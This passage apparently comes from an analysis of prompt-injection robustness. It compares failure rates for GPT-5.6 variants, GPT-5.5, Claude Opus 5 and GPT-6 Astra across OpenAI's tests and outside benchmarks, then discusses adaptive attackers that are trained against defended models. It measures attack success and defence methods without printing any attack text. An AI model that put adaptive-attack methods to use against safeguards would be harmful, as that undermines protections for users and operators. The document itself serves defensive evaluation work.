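Other attackers' prompts provide a check on OpenAI's tests. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results from Anthropic, a competitor, on a benchmark of indirect injections. The table compares them with the average rates in OpenAI's own indirect tests, reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Terra and Luna are the other two versions of GPT-5.6, and a dash means these sources give no figure.

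| Model | OpenAI's tests, per attempt | Outside benchmark, 1 attempt | Outside benchmark, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | – | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | – | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 0.2% | 2.0% |

On the outside benchmark, Sol was hardly more robust than GPT-5.5, even though OpenAI had trained Sol on the stronger attacker. This suggests that the latest step added little protection against other people's attacks. The comparison doesn't measure the method's total benefit, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.5 on attacks from earlier versions of the attacker. Opus 5 did far better without training on attacks from GPT-Red, which OpenAI keeps internal.

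The two tests also rank the three versions of GPT-5.6 in opposite orders. Luna had the lowest failure rate in OpenAI's tests and the highest on the outside benchmark. The differences in OpenAI's tests are less than a point and may not mean much, but those on the benchmark are large. A low average failure rate against GPT-Red is therefore a poor guide to how a model will do against other attackers.

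Anthropic had an interest in these results, but Sol failed even more often in a later test for OpenAI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test by Gray Swan, an AI security evaluation firm, using 1,810 selected attacks from contests held in 2026. The estimated chance that an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, the next flagship model. The two benchmarks probably contain different attacks, which would explain why Sol's figures differ.

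OpenAI continued to use the GPT-Red approach in training Astra, and its own tests show a larger improvement than Gray Swan's. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injection attempts, up from 96.23% for Sol, so the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18, compared with about three in Gray Swan's test. At an average failure rate of 0.21% per attempt, the chance of a success within 15 attempts is at most 3%, so Gray Swan's attacks must have been harder for Astra than OpenAI's. Astra also differs from Sol in much more than its robustness training, so even the threefold improvement can't be credited to GPT-Red alone.

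Gray Swan's set of attacks is fixed, and a defence can look better against fixed attacks than against an attacker trained against it. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks* compares two ways of teaching a model to ignore injected text, training its outputs and training its internal activations. On the open model GPT-OSS-20B, one set of stored attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time against output training and 29.6% against activation training. The order reversed when a new attacker was trained against each defended model, with success rates of 57.4% against output training and 37.0% against activation training.

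GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 during OpenAI's tests and adapt its drafts, but it had been trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. A harder test would be to continue training it against the finished GPT-5.6 until its success rate stopped rising, then measure its success with a judge not used in the training.
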